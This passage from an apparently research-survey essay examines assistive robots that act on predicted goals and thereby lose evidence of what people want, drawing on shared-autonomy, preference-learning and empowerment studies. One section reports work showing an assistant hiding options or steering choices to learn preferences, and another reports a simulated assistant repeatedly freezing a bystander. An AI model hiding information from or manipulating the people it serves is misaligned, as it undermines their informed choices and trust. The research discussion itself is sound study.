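Patel and Chernova criticise systems that simply perform whatever action they predict. This design destroys evidence of the person's goal. If such a robot predicts that the tea box will be on the counter at eight, it puts the box there. A record of where objects are will then match the prediction whether or not the person wanted tea. Any error in the prediction can grow if engineers later retrain the model on records of the robot's own actions.

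The robot can do some steps, such as filling the kettle, without losing evidence of the person's goal. Carrying a full kettle is also more tiring than reaching for a box, so here the robot can take over that step and leave the more revealing one to the person. The choice is harder when one step is both tiring and revealing, such as fetching a heavy pan that the person needs for only one of two recipes.

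Aronson and Admoni's limit on regret does not help when a robot acts early, because it relies on the person's commands, and a person gives no command for a step the robot has already taken.

### People go along with wrong help

The person can still respond when the tea arrives, but their response may be hard to interpret. Suppose they accept tea 95% of the time when they wanted it and 60% of the time when they wanted coffee.

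| What the robot sees | Probability if they want tea | Probability if they want coffee | Belief in tea afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reach for the teapot | 90% | 10% | 0.93 |
| Unaided reach for the filters | 10% | 90% | 0.14 |
| Accepts the tea | 95% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Rejects the tea | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |

Acceptance is weak evidence because people often accept the tea whichever drink they wanted. By Bayes' rule, it raises the belief that the person wanted tea from 0.60 to only 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.24) ≈ 0.70. Averaged over acceptance and rejection, the person's response removes only 0.14 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.51, so bringing the tea early destroys nearly three quarters of the evidence.

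A robot that allows for this will be uncertain but calibrated, with a belief of 0.70, while one that treats acceptance as a free choice will be overconfident, with a belief of 0.93. If the overconfident robot considers pouring hot water, which had a threshold of 0.80 in the earlier example, it will calculate an expected gain of 6.6 from an action that loses 4.8 on average.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging, and the robot assumes the shopper could also see a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. If the shopper never saw the cheaper pack, the purchase isn't evidence of a taste for flashy packaging. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot becomes more confident in the opposite of what the person wants. Some kinds of error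 do much less harm than others, so a designer who isn't sure which options people had may be able to err in the safer direction.

In the kitchen, once the robot has brought tea, the person must choose between having tea now and having coffee after putting the tea away. The harder it is to put the tea away, the less the robot learns when they accept it. If someone who has trouble reaching the cupboard accepts unwanted tea 90% of the time, acceptance raises the robot's belief that they wanted tea only from 0.60 to 0.61. The robot may therefore lose the most evidence about the people who most need its help.

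People sometimes give in to a robot's guess, as some of Aronson and Admoni's participants did with the wrong cup. A person may also change their mind because of what the robot does, rather than just put up with the wrong result. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot that estimates both a person's goal and their willingness to switch. It uses these estimates to guide people towards a better goal, and follows their lead when insisting would lose their trust. In the tea example, the robot would similarly estimate the 60% for each person instead of assuming it is zero.

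### Commands become responses to the robot

In shared control, the person keeps giving commands while the robot helps, so the robot can keep observing their behaviour. But it is hard to tell how much of that behaviour reflects their goal.

One risk is that the robot counts its own movements as evidence. To save computation, many goal predictors look only at where the arm started and where it is now. That works when the person alone has moved the arm. If the robot thinks the person wants the cup, however, it moves the arm towards the cup, and the predictor then treats the arm's new position as further evidence for the cup. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* describes this as positive feedback and prevents it by using only the person's commands:

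$$p(\xi \mid g) = \prod_t \pi^{\text{usr}}_t(u_t \mid x_t, g)$$

Here $\xi$ is the record so far, $u_t$ is the person's command at time $t$, $x_t$ is the arm's position, and $\pi^{\text{usr}}_t$ is the probability of that command if the person's goal is $g$. When the person gives no command, the arm may still move, but the belief stays the same.

This removes the robot's movements from the calculation but not their effect on the person, because the formula treats each command as though the person were ignoring the assistance. Suppose the arm is lined up with a canteen and the assistance is pulling the arm to the right, so the person pushes left to hold it still. The formula counts that push as evidence that the person wants whatever is to the left of the canteen.

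The same paper reports a study in which ten people used the system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, and some of them clearly changed their input in response to the assistance. One participant let the robot do most of the task and gave only enough input to steer it to the right object. In three trials, this person never gave a command along one axis, because the robot was already moving that way for all three objects. Some people who preferred a simpler form of assistance often gave commands that opposed the robot's movement. People with the same goal could therefore give very different commands. To account for this, the paper suggests modelling the interaction as a game in which each side responds to the other.

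In experiments for *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), participants gave fewer commands when they could see the probabilities the robot assigned to each goal. This saves effort, but it also means that people may stop giving commands for different reasons. A person who can see that the robot is right may stop because there is nothing to correct, while one who can't see the probabilities may be waiting to find out where the arm is going.

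### Tidying removes traces of what people want

People also leave evidence of their goals in the objects they set out. If someone sets out a mug, a spoon and a paper filter and then goes to answer the door, anyone who looks at the counter can tell that they were making coffee. A robot that clears the counter in the meantime removes that evidence, even though it hasn't interrupted anyone.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a way to use such traces. Their starting point is that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a room contains an unbroken vase in a spot where people could easily have knocked it over, they have probably been taking care to avoid it. The method, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works as follows:

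1. The robot observes the current state of the room, $s_0$.
2. It considers different possible preferences, $\theta$, such as caring or not caring about the vase.
3. For each one, it uses the noisily rational model to calculate how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room in this state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

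4. It selects the preferences that best explain the room, allowing for what was likely in advance, and combines them with its instructions.

In small simulated worlds, a robot told only to reach a purple door learned to walk around a vase. Another, given no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and began picking apples. A third saw that a battery was missing and a toy train was still running, so it put the remaining battery in the train to keep it going.

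The method assumes that the person has been acting in the room and the robot hasn't. This is true on the robot's first day, but not after it starts tidying. Shah and colleagues point out that a robot needs to know how the world changes by itself to tell whether a person caused some feature of the world. By the same logic, the robot needs to know which features it caused itself. Otherwise, a robot that lines up the mugs every night could mistake the neat row for evidence of the person's preference.

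In their tests of timing, when the robot assumed that the person had been active for only a step or two, it could infer little, because one or two actions are compatible with many goals. A robot that has just tidied a kitchen has a similar difficulty, because the kitchen shows only what the person has done since. When the robot assumed that the person had been active for much longer than they had, it wrongly concluded that someone who had picked only two apples in 100 steps couldn't care much about apples. A robot that doesn't account for having emptied the basket could make the same mistake.

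People also leave no evidence of a preference they have never needed to act on. In one test, a vase stood far from any sensible route the person could have taken, so the robot could infer nothing from finding it intact, and walked into it. The robot avoided the vase only when it was unsure where the person had started, because some of the possible routes then passed the vase.

Lost traces are probably the easiest kind of evidence loss to prevent. The robot can photograph the counter before clearing it and keep a log of what it moved. It can't recover what the person would have added next, so it should leave half-finished work alone unless there is a good reason to move it.

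### The person never finds out what they like

Sometimes people don't yet know their own preferences. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Chan gives the example of durian and other divisive foods, which people may have to try before they know whether they like them. If a robot always provides the familiar option, its user may never form the preference that the robot is trying to infer.

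Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied this problem mathematically. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs are unknown at first, like a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three stages:

1. The person requests an option, based on what has happened so far.
2. The robot chooses an option, which may be a different one.
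3. The person experiences the result. The robot doesn't see how good it was, so it can learn only from later requests.

If the person already knows what they like and requests the best option more often than any other, the robot can provide whatever they have requested most often. This corrects the person's occasional slips, and the robot makes only a finite number of mistakes on average.

The paper's Proposition 4 shows that the same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose they know exactly how much they like tea but have little experience of coffee, which they would prefer if they drank it more. They try one bad cup of coffee and start asking for tea. Eventually, they ask for tea on a morning when it is also the drink they have requested most, so the robot serves it. Drinking tea teaches them nothing about coffee, so they ask for tea again the next day, which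 increases tea's lead in past requests. From then on, neither the request nor the robot's choice changes. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with a probability above zero, so the average loss doesn't shrink to zero over time.

The person in the proposition always requests whatever has seemed best so far. Such a person can also get stuck when choosing alone, so the proposition doesn't show that the robot caused the problem. The simulations provide better evidence of harm. They used five strategies for learning which of four options was best, over 50 rounds in which each option succeeded or failed with an unknown probability. The table shows the average number of extra successes from the robot's help when it had the right model of the person's learning and when it assumed that the person already knew the best option.

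| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of learning | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to the chance that each option is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
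| Near-optimal trade-off between trying and choosing | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong assumption, the robot's help was worse than no help for four of the five strategies, probably because the robot treated the person's experiments as slips and overrode them. For three of the strategies, the wrong assumption also left the robot with a worse estimate of the options after watching five choices than it would have had after watching none.

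A robot can prevent the permanent failure by occasionally providing each option regardless of requests, as long as the person requests the option with the best average so far more often than they request any other. It has to keep doing this forever, but less and less often. For example, it could serve coffee on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 10 of the first 100 days but only 100 of the first 10,000. The person keeps learning about coffee, and the average loss per day falls towards zero.

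Chan and colleagues also prove that no robot can help well unless the person's behaviour is informative. With $N$ options that are equally likely to be the best, a robot that chooses wrongly with probability at most $f$ must have received at least

$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about the best option from the person's choices. For four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, people whose early choices revealed more about the best option also did better with the robot's help, with a correlation of −0.82 between information and loss. The strategy of repeating successes and switching after failures is poor for a person alone, but it reveals the result of every round, and a robot that understands it can in theory do as well as anyone could.

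Chan criticizes this work in the 2026 post-mortem and observes that almost nobody in AI safety has built on it. Chan's main explanation is that such models are too hard to apply to large AI systems and complicated settings, and didn't prove very fruitful as theory. Chan also thinks narrowing the original project to bandits removed most of what made it interesting. The paper acknowledges that its options don't change over time and that simple rules stand in for people. The results therefore show that a robot can stop someone from learning what they like, but not how often this happens in real homes.

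### Whether corrections and repetition make up for the loss

Early action can still produce evidence of the person's goal, because the person can reject wrong help. In the kitchen example, a rejection lowers the robot's belief that the person wants tea from 0.60 to 0.16, almost as far as an unaided reach for the coffee filters does. Wang and colleagues' work on robot arms also shows that the timing of a correction can help reveal what the person wanted.

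But coffee drinkers reject the tea only 40% of the time, so the robot's best guess about the drink after seeing the person's response is right 73% of the time, compared with 90% after an unaided step. If coffee drinkers accepted unwanted tea less than about 17% of the time, the robot would guess better after bringing tea than after waiting. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how readily people correct the robot, which a designer can measure. Whether the correction is worth the trouble it causes the person is a separate question.

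Corrections can also come late. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people often can't tell that a robot has misread their goal until its movement clearly departs from what they wanted, and by then they need a large correction. The paper's remedy is to have the robot exaggerate its direction early, for instance by heading unmistakably for the tissues, so the person can object sooner.

A robot can also fail to interpret a clear correction. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes someone trying to open a drawer with a robot arm when the robot's only known goals are a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad is next to the drawer, so the robot gradually settles on the notepad as the person's goal. When the person steers towards the drawer, the robot keeps pulling towards the notepad, and the arm gets stuck between them.

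In the worst case, the robot leaves the person no way to correct it. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) tested a system in which the joystick's effect depends on the robot's belief about the person's goal. While the robot is unsure, the joystick selects a goal, but once the robot is confident, the joystick only adjusts how the arm reaches that goal. The researchers simulated people who headed for one coffee cup and then wanted another. The longer they had pursued the first cup, the harder it was to switch, because no joystick movement led to the second cup any more. The researchers fixed this by training the system to keep commands that could change the robot's belief.

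Household tasks repeat, so a robot that misses the evidence today can get it tomorrow, provided it interprets each response correctly and people keep responding in the same way. In the kitchen example, if the person's preference never changes, about five acceptances give the robot as much information as watching the person take one step unaided. Repetition doesn't help with a one-off task, such as cooking for guests, and it may help less over time if people get tired of rejecting unwanted tea.

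If the robot misinterprets acceptance, repetition makes the error worse. Suppose it fetches tea immediately on 100 mornings, as the simple threshold of 0.44 allows. The person wants tea on 60 of them but accepts it on about 81. If the robot counts every acceptance as a morning when the person wanted tea, it will raise its starting belief from 0.60 to 0.81. If its designer then accounts for the value of waiting, the threshold for acting immediately rises to 0.75, but the robot's belief is already above that. It keeps fetching tea before the person has done anything, so it never sees the unaided steps that would correct its estimate.

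### When an assistant hides information for the person's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, first released in 2024, that even a perfect assistant should sometimes obstruct information. They study an assistant whose only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, though it doesn't know what they are. The assistant and the person may each have only a partial view of the world. An action *interferes with observation* if another available action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but left the person better informed.

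In one example, a person has to choose which version of some software to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's computer but can't tell the person. Its best option is to hide the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the person chooses will work. If the assistant could communicate freely with the person, it wouldn't need to interfere. Even when it can't, someone who knows that it hides only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

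Emmons and colleagues also identify learning a person's preferences as a reason for an assistant to interfere. For example, a person might be choosing between two computers that are both suited to ordinary processing. Their choice won't show the assistant whether they generally prefer computers built for graphics processing. The assistant can find out by making one of the two look like a graphics machine and seeing which the person picks. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer.

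A further reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the person follows the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, the expected value is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual makes mistakes much more likely when the difference is 1, and it helps little when the difference is 7 because the person would rarely choose wrongly with the summary anyway.

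These results concern what the person can observe about the world, not what the robot can observe about the person, so they don't show that a robot should destroy evidence of someone's goal. However, one action can affect both. A robot that hides stale coffee spares the person a bad cup, but it also learns less from their choice of tea, because coffee no longer appeared to be available.

### How to detect evidence loss

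A designer can't detect evidence loss from acceptance rates alone, because a high rate may mean that the robot is usually right or that people rarely object. The most direct test is to withhold help on random occasions and see what people do without it:

1. When the robot has decided to act, it holds back on a random one in ten occasions.
2. It records the person's next step, then helps as usual if they still need it.
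3. The designer compares what people choose on these occasions with what they accept when the robot acts.

In the kitchen example, the person would reach for the teapot on 58% of the mornings when the robot withholds help, but would accept tea on 81% of the other mornings. Correcting the first figure for the 10% of steps that point the wrong way implies that they want tea on (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 60% of mornings. The gap between 60% and 81% shows that the person often accepts tea they wouldn't have chosen.

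The occasions when the robot withholds help have to be random. If it withheld help only when it was unsure, the mornings without help would include more of the unusual ones, and comparing them with the other mornings would be misleading. Random withholding also lets a designer estimate the difference between life with and without the robot, the comparison Patel and Chernova make. Nobody can observe both on the same morning, but the designer can compare the average outcomes of mornings with and without help.

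Chan and colleagues simulated a related trade-off in a version of the bandit where the robot sees the person's choice only if it lets them act instead of acting itself. The robots that learned to perform well first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally acted on what they had learned. Observing the person was therefore worth some lost opportunities to act, although these robots did most of it in one period instead of at random.

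Withholding help usually loses little when the robot is unsure, since waiting may be the better choice anyway. When the robot was 98% sure of tea in the earlier example, waiting a step lost about 2.9, so withholding on one morning in 20 would lose an average of about 0.15 a morning. The test is slow for a single user. A robot that withholds help on one morning in ten takes about ten months to collect 30 such mornings, and the 58% would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Combining data from many homes is faster but can make it harder to identify the people who almost never object.

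The person's expectations can also spoil the test. Someone who is used to the robot bringing tea may stand and wait for it, and the robot may wrongly record this as "no preference". Withholding help for several days in a row, with the person's agreement, gives them time to go back to their own routine. A designer shouldn't withhold help at random when even a short delay could hurt someone, such as when they are about to fall.

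Designers can test a shared-control system more quickly, without participants, by running it with no user commands and tracking the probability it assigns to each goal. If the probability of a goal rises as the arm moves towards it, the system is counting its own movements as evidence of what the person wants.

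## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

A robot can do useful work while it waits for evidence. Tea and coffee both need hot water, so the robot in the kitchen example can boil the kettle while it watches what the person does next. Suppose hot water is worth 4 to the person whichever drink they want. If the robot boils the kettle first and then uses the person's next step to choose which box to fetch, the expected value is 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. If it fetches the tea immediately and then boils the kettle, the expected value is 2.8 + 4 = 6.8. The robot does two jobs either way, but doing the shared job first is worth 2.7 more, which is the value of waiting calculated earlier.

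The robot could also bring both boxes. If they arrive one step later and the person loses 2 by having to put one away, this is worth 7 − 2 = 5, slightly less than the 5.5 from waiting and fetching one box. Bringing both would be better if the person's next step matched their drink less than about 87% of the time.

Preparation may not help if the robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. Hot water is worth 4 to someone who wants tea or coffee, but nothing to someone who set down the mug for cold milk.

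### Choosing the best action on average

Engineers can't list every useful preparation in advance, so they need a rule that finds them. Javdani and colleagues' *hindsight optimisation*, also known as QMDP, scores each action by its average value over the possible goals:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the robot's belief in goal $g$, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then giving the best help towards $g$, assuming the robot knows the goal from then on. The robot solves one planning problem for each goal and averages the values, weighted by $b(g)$. This is far quicker than planning for every way its belief might change.

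Boiling the kettle scores well because it has a high value for both drinks. In shared control, moving a robot arm to the right scores well if all the likely objects are on the right. The robot can therefore start helping while it is still unsure of the goal, whereas a *predict-then-act* system waits until one goal is probable enough.

Javdani and colleagues compared the two approaches in their ten-person study, described earlier. With hindsight optimisation, people finished faster and gave less joystick input, but their ratings were mixed because some felt they were trading control for speed.

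The researchers later tested the method on feeding. People said the robot helped most at the start, when it turned the fork the right way and moved it close to all the bites of food. That was the slowest part of the task, and the robot could do it without knowing which bite they wanted. In another experiment, a person wrapped one box while the robot had to stamp a different one. If the person seemed to be heading for either the green box or the white one, the robot could start on the others. Javdani (2017) reports in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* that hindsight optimisation also reduced people's idle time and their collisions with the robot, compared with methods that predict a single goal.

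More recent systems apply the same average to other kinds of help. *NOPA* (2023) plans for a home helper by weighing the probability that a plan will achieve the person's goal against the cost of the helper's actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) also uses what the person says to infer the goal. It compares hindsight optimisation with an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursues only that goal. In puzzles with locked doors, the quickest route to the most likely goal sometimes made another goal unreachable. Hindsight optimisation kept both reachable, while the random assistant did so less reliably. In one puzzle where the inferences were wrong, hindsight optimisation failed, but the random assistant sometimes picked the right goal by luck.

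### Why averaging gives evidence no value

The weakness of hindsight optimisation is that its definition of $Q_g$ assumes the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, whatever it does now. The robot therefore has no reason to gather or preserve information about the goal. Turner and colleagues make a similar simplification, since the robot in their model can't affect when the person reveals the goal.

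In the kitchen, this can lead the robot to choose the wrong preparation. Suppose that instead of boiling the kettle, it could set up both the teapot and the coffee machine, which is worth 5 whichever drink the person wants. This does the person's next step for them, so the robot learns nothing from that step and has to wait for the one after, when the right box is worth only 4.

| Preparation | Value of the preparation | Later help, as the rule estimates it | Later help, in fact | Rule's total | Actual total |
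|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Set up the teapot and coffee machine | 5 | 7 | 2.8 | 12 | 7.8 |

The rule assumes the robot will fetch the right box at the next step in both cases, so it selects the preparation that is worth slightly more by itself. The rule doesn't account for evidence loss, so this choice is worth 1.7 less overall than the alternative.

The same assumption can make the robot wait too long. Suppose that the person's steps revealed nothing about the goal and there was no kettle to boil. Fetching the tea immediately would have an expected value of 2.8, but the rule would give waiting a value of 7 because it assumes that the robot will know the goal after waiting. The robot would therefore wait, and at the next step it would wait again for the same reason. At the last step, fetching the tea would have an expected value of −0.8, so the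 robot would never help.

Javdani's thesis extends the method by learning how people change their behaviour when the robot helps. The robot can then better predict what a person will do, for example that they will stop steering once the arm is moving the right way. But as long as it averages over goals as before, it still doesn't favour actions for revealing the goal.

### An assistant that can look ahead

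Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, use the same average and recognise the same limitation. They add an optional search that corrects it:

1. The assistant considers an action, including doing nothing.
2. It draws a goal at random according to its belief, and simulates what a person with that goal would do next.
3. It updates its belief as though it had really seen that response.
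4. It works out the best help it could give with the new belief, looking further ahead if there is time.
5. It repeats this for several simulated responses and averages the results.

An action now scores higher if people with different goals would respond to it differently, because the response lets the assistant give better-informed help later. However, Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No efficient general method is known for such problems, so the assistant can look only a few steps ahead.

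They also study a simpler case in which wrong help does no harm and people always accept help that suits their goal. Each time, the assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. If the person turns it down and does something else, the goals that remain have at most half the probability they had before. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore no more than

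$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

which is the assistant's initial uncertainty in bits. With 64 equally likely goals, it should expect at most six rejections. In some tasks, no assistant can expect fewer than half the maximum.

This result is optimistic for early action because mistakes carry no penalty and the assistant always learns from them. Neither condition holds in the kitchen example, where the wrong box carries a penalty of 8 and coffee drinkers accept unwanted tea 60% of the time. The result applies better to a robot that opens doors or suggests shortcuts, whose help people can easily ignore.

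Fern and colleagues tested the assistant with 12 computer science students playing two games. In one, players crossed a grid to collect wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open one door in advance. It reduced the number of actions players took by 51% or 55%, depending on the version, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for an assistant that knew the goal.

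In the other game, players cooked one of eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but the researchers didn't let it pour them because pouring is irreversible. One version calculated its averages as though it would always give ideal help afterwards. It waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, and saved 54% of actions. Another version calculated them as though it would help only once and the person would do everything else. It acted sooner and saved 64%. The first version probably undervalued acting early because its calculations treated its later help as perfectly informed.

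Looking ahead helped less than the theory might suggest. With simulated players, the deepest search raised the savings in the door game from 54% to 62%, but took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. It made no real difference in the cooking game. Players in these games usually revealed their goals soon even if the assistant did nothing, so there was little to gain from planning for future evidence. The model also assumes that people act as though the assistant weren't there, so it can't account for someone waiting for help instead of taking a step that would reveal their goal.

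The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates a person's limitations, such as how much they can remember, and then chooses between doing nothing, suggesting an action and giving a reminder. Someone who has forgotten where the tea is may need only the reminder. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot updates its belief after each move the person makes and then responds. The paper points out that what a move reveals depends on the person's overall strategy. Someone who knows that the robot is watching might reach for the teapot early to show it what they want, so their reach would be stronger evidence than the same reach by someone who didn't know.

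### Making the person's next action more revealing

Other systems act to get evidence. Suppose the robot could make the person's next step match their drink 98% of the time instead of 90%. Waiting for that step would then be worth 0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 8 = 6.7 instead of 5.5, so the robot should influence the step if the burden on the person is less than the gain of 1.2. Asking a question can also get this information, but the person has to stop and answer.

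In *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) apply this idea to shared control. Their robot can move to a position where the person's next command will reveal more about the goal, even if that isn't the most direct way to make progress. It balances these moves against moves towards the goal it has inferred so far.

Choosing a control mode can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a robot with one goal to its upper right and one to its lower right, horizontal joystick movement doesn't show which goal the person wants. If the robot switches the joystick to vertical movement, the person has to push up or down, which immediately shows which goal they want. Gopinath and Argall's earlier work changed only the control mode. *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, by Gopinath,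 Thompson and Argall, also lets the robot change its position.

Their robot scores each nearby combination of position and mode, $s$, with

$$D(s) = I(\phi; g \mid s) - \lambda \sum_g b(g)\,\lVert g - q \rVert$$

The first term is the mutual information between the person's next signal, $\phi$, and their goal, $g$, given what the robot has already seen. The second is the average distance from the robot's position, $q$, to the possible goals, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters. The robot therefore favors positions where the next signal should tell it more about the goal and that are close to where the person probably wants to go.

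The system also learns how accurately each person uses the controls. Gopinath and colleagues used a sip-and-puff device, which people operate by inhaling and exhaling through a tube. Someone may puff when they mean to sip, and a robot that ignores such errors will give too much weight to a single signal.

The person and the robot take turns:

1. The person steers, and the robot blends in its own movement if it is confident enough about the goal.
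2. When the person has given no command for about two seconds, the robot takes its turn.
3. If the robot is still unsure, it moves to the most revealing nearby position, switches the control mode, or does both. If it is confident, it moves towards the goal.
4. The person takes over again once the robot has finished. They can't interrupt its turn.

Nine people used the system to steer a simulated robot to one of three or four goals. The robot could move horizontally, move vertically or rotate, but only one at a time. In the comparison condition, when it was the robot's turn to act, it moved towards the goal it estimated to be most likely. Each condition had 216 trials.

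The evidence-seeking robot took some detours, but people finished faster overall. They switched modes less often, took fewer turns and spent a smaller share of the time steering. When the robot helped towards the right goal, its help was stronger because it was more confident. The success rate was similar, at 93% compared with 90%, and workload ratings didn't differ significantly.

Participants rated the evidence-seeking robot higher for working out their goal quickly, but thought the other robot was more effective at helping them move towards it. A sideways move doesn't look like progress, even if it saves time later. The study was small and used a point moving on a screen, where a detour matters little. Moving a full fork away from someone's mouth to find out what they want next would be much harder to justify.

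### Giving the person more options

A robot can also help without inferring a goal at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, have the assistant increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much they can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions the person could take from situation $s$, and $S_T$ is the situation afterwards. If each sequence has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach. Clearing a chair out of the way might increase that number from 4 to 16, which would raise empowerment from 2 bits to 4.

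In one of their examples, a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers door B and opens only that one. An empowering robot opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C. Similarly, a robot that brings both boxes to the kitchen counter doesn't need to guess which one the person will use.

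Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid, where the assistant had to move heavy blocks out of a person's way. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
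| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was clearly better when the list of goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. Empowerment avoided this problem, but it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a good list. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when both were stuck would move the block away.

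They also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the software instead simulated ten random sequences of actions from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained to increase this variation, compared with 17% for one trained without it.

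The better copilot mostly slowed and steadied the lander. Players said they had less control over the left and right thrusters. They rated their overall control higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Higher measured empowerment therefore doesn't guarantee that people feel more in control.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes a different approach with a coding assistant. The assistant completes only text that a language model can easily predict and stops before the first real choice, so the programmer skips the routine parts but still makes the design decisions. A household robot could follow the same principle by boiling the water and letting the person choose the drink. The robot could then still learn what the person wants from that choice.

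### When more options are the wrong aim

People often want to do things that reduce their options, such as locking the front door at night or brewing the last of the tea. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings, acknowledges that maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits what else they can do. The method also requires observing the person's actions, which may be difficult in practice, and assumes there is only one person to help.

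That last assumption is a problem in most homes. A robot that clears a path for one person's wheelchair may leave the chairs in front of someone else's desk. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of effect in simulated grids containing an assistant, the user it served and a bystander. The bystander was counted as disempowered if they had less influence over what happened next than they would have had with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated layouts per row.

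| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant could harm the bystander without having a reason to. In one layout, it parked on the square the bystander was trying to reach and stayed there. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When it could freeze people, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving near the user. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

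Empowerment harmed bystanders less than goal inference did when the assistant had more power, but it still disempowered them in more than a quarter of layouts. These rates are hard to apply to real homes because the grids were only five squares wide, the measure covered only three steps ahead, and the bystander never adapted or complained.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes another measure, based on how wide a range of possible goals each person could achieve, combined across everyone affected. The method doesn't involve inferring what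 people currently want, on the grounds that goals change and behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

Any such sum requires deciding how much weight to give each person. Equal weights can be unfair because the same loss of help can affect two people very differently. If a robot stops clearing the hallway for someone in a wheelchair to save their partner a few steps around a chair, the person in the wheelchair may be unable to leave the room.

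## Asking, announcing, or acting and accepting correction

A robot that is unsure what someone wants can ask. In the kitchen example, a truthful answer arrives before the person has taken another step, so bringing the right box is still worth 10. If stopping to answer reduces that value by 1.5, asking is worth 8.5, compared with 5.5 for waiting and 2.8 for fetching the tea immediately. If the person is on the phone and answering reduces the value by 6, asking is worth only 4, so the robot should wait. Waiting is better whenever the reduction is more than 4.5.

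### Imperfect answers and the cost of interrupting

People don't always give a usable answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied simulated robots that had failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and could either act on their own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The simulated person's reply was right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the kitchen robot got replies of this quality, and waited for the person's next step after an unhelpful one, asking would be worth

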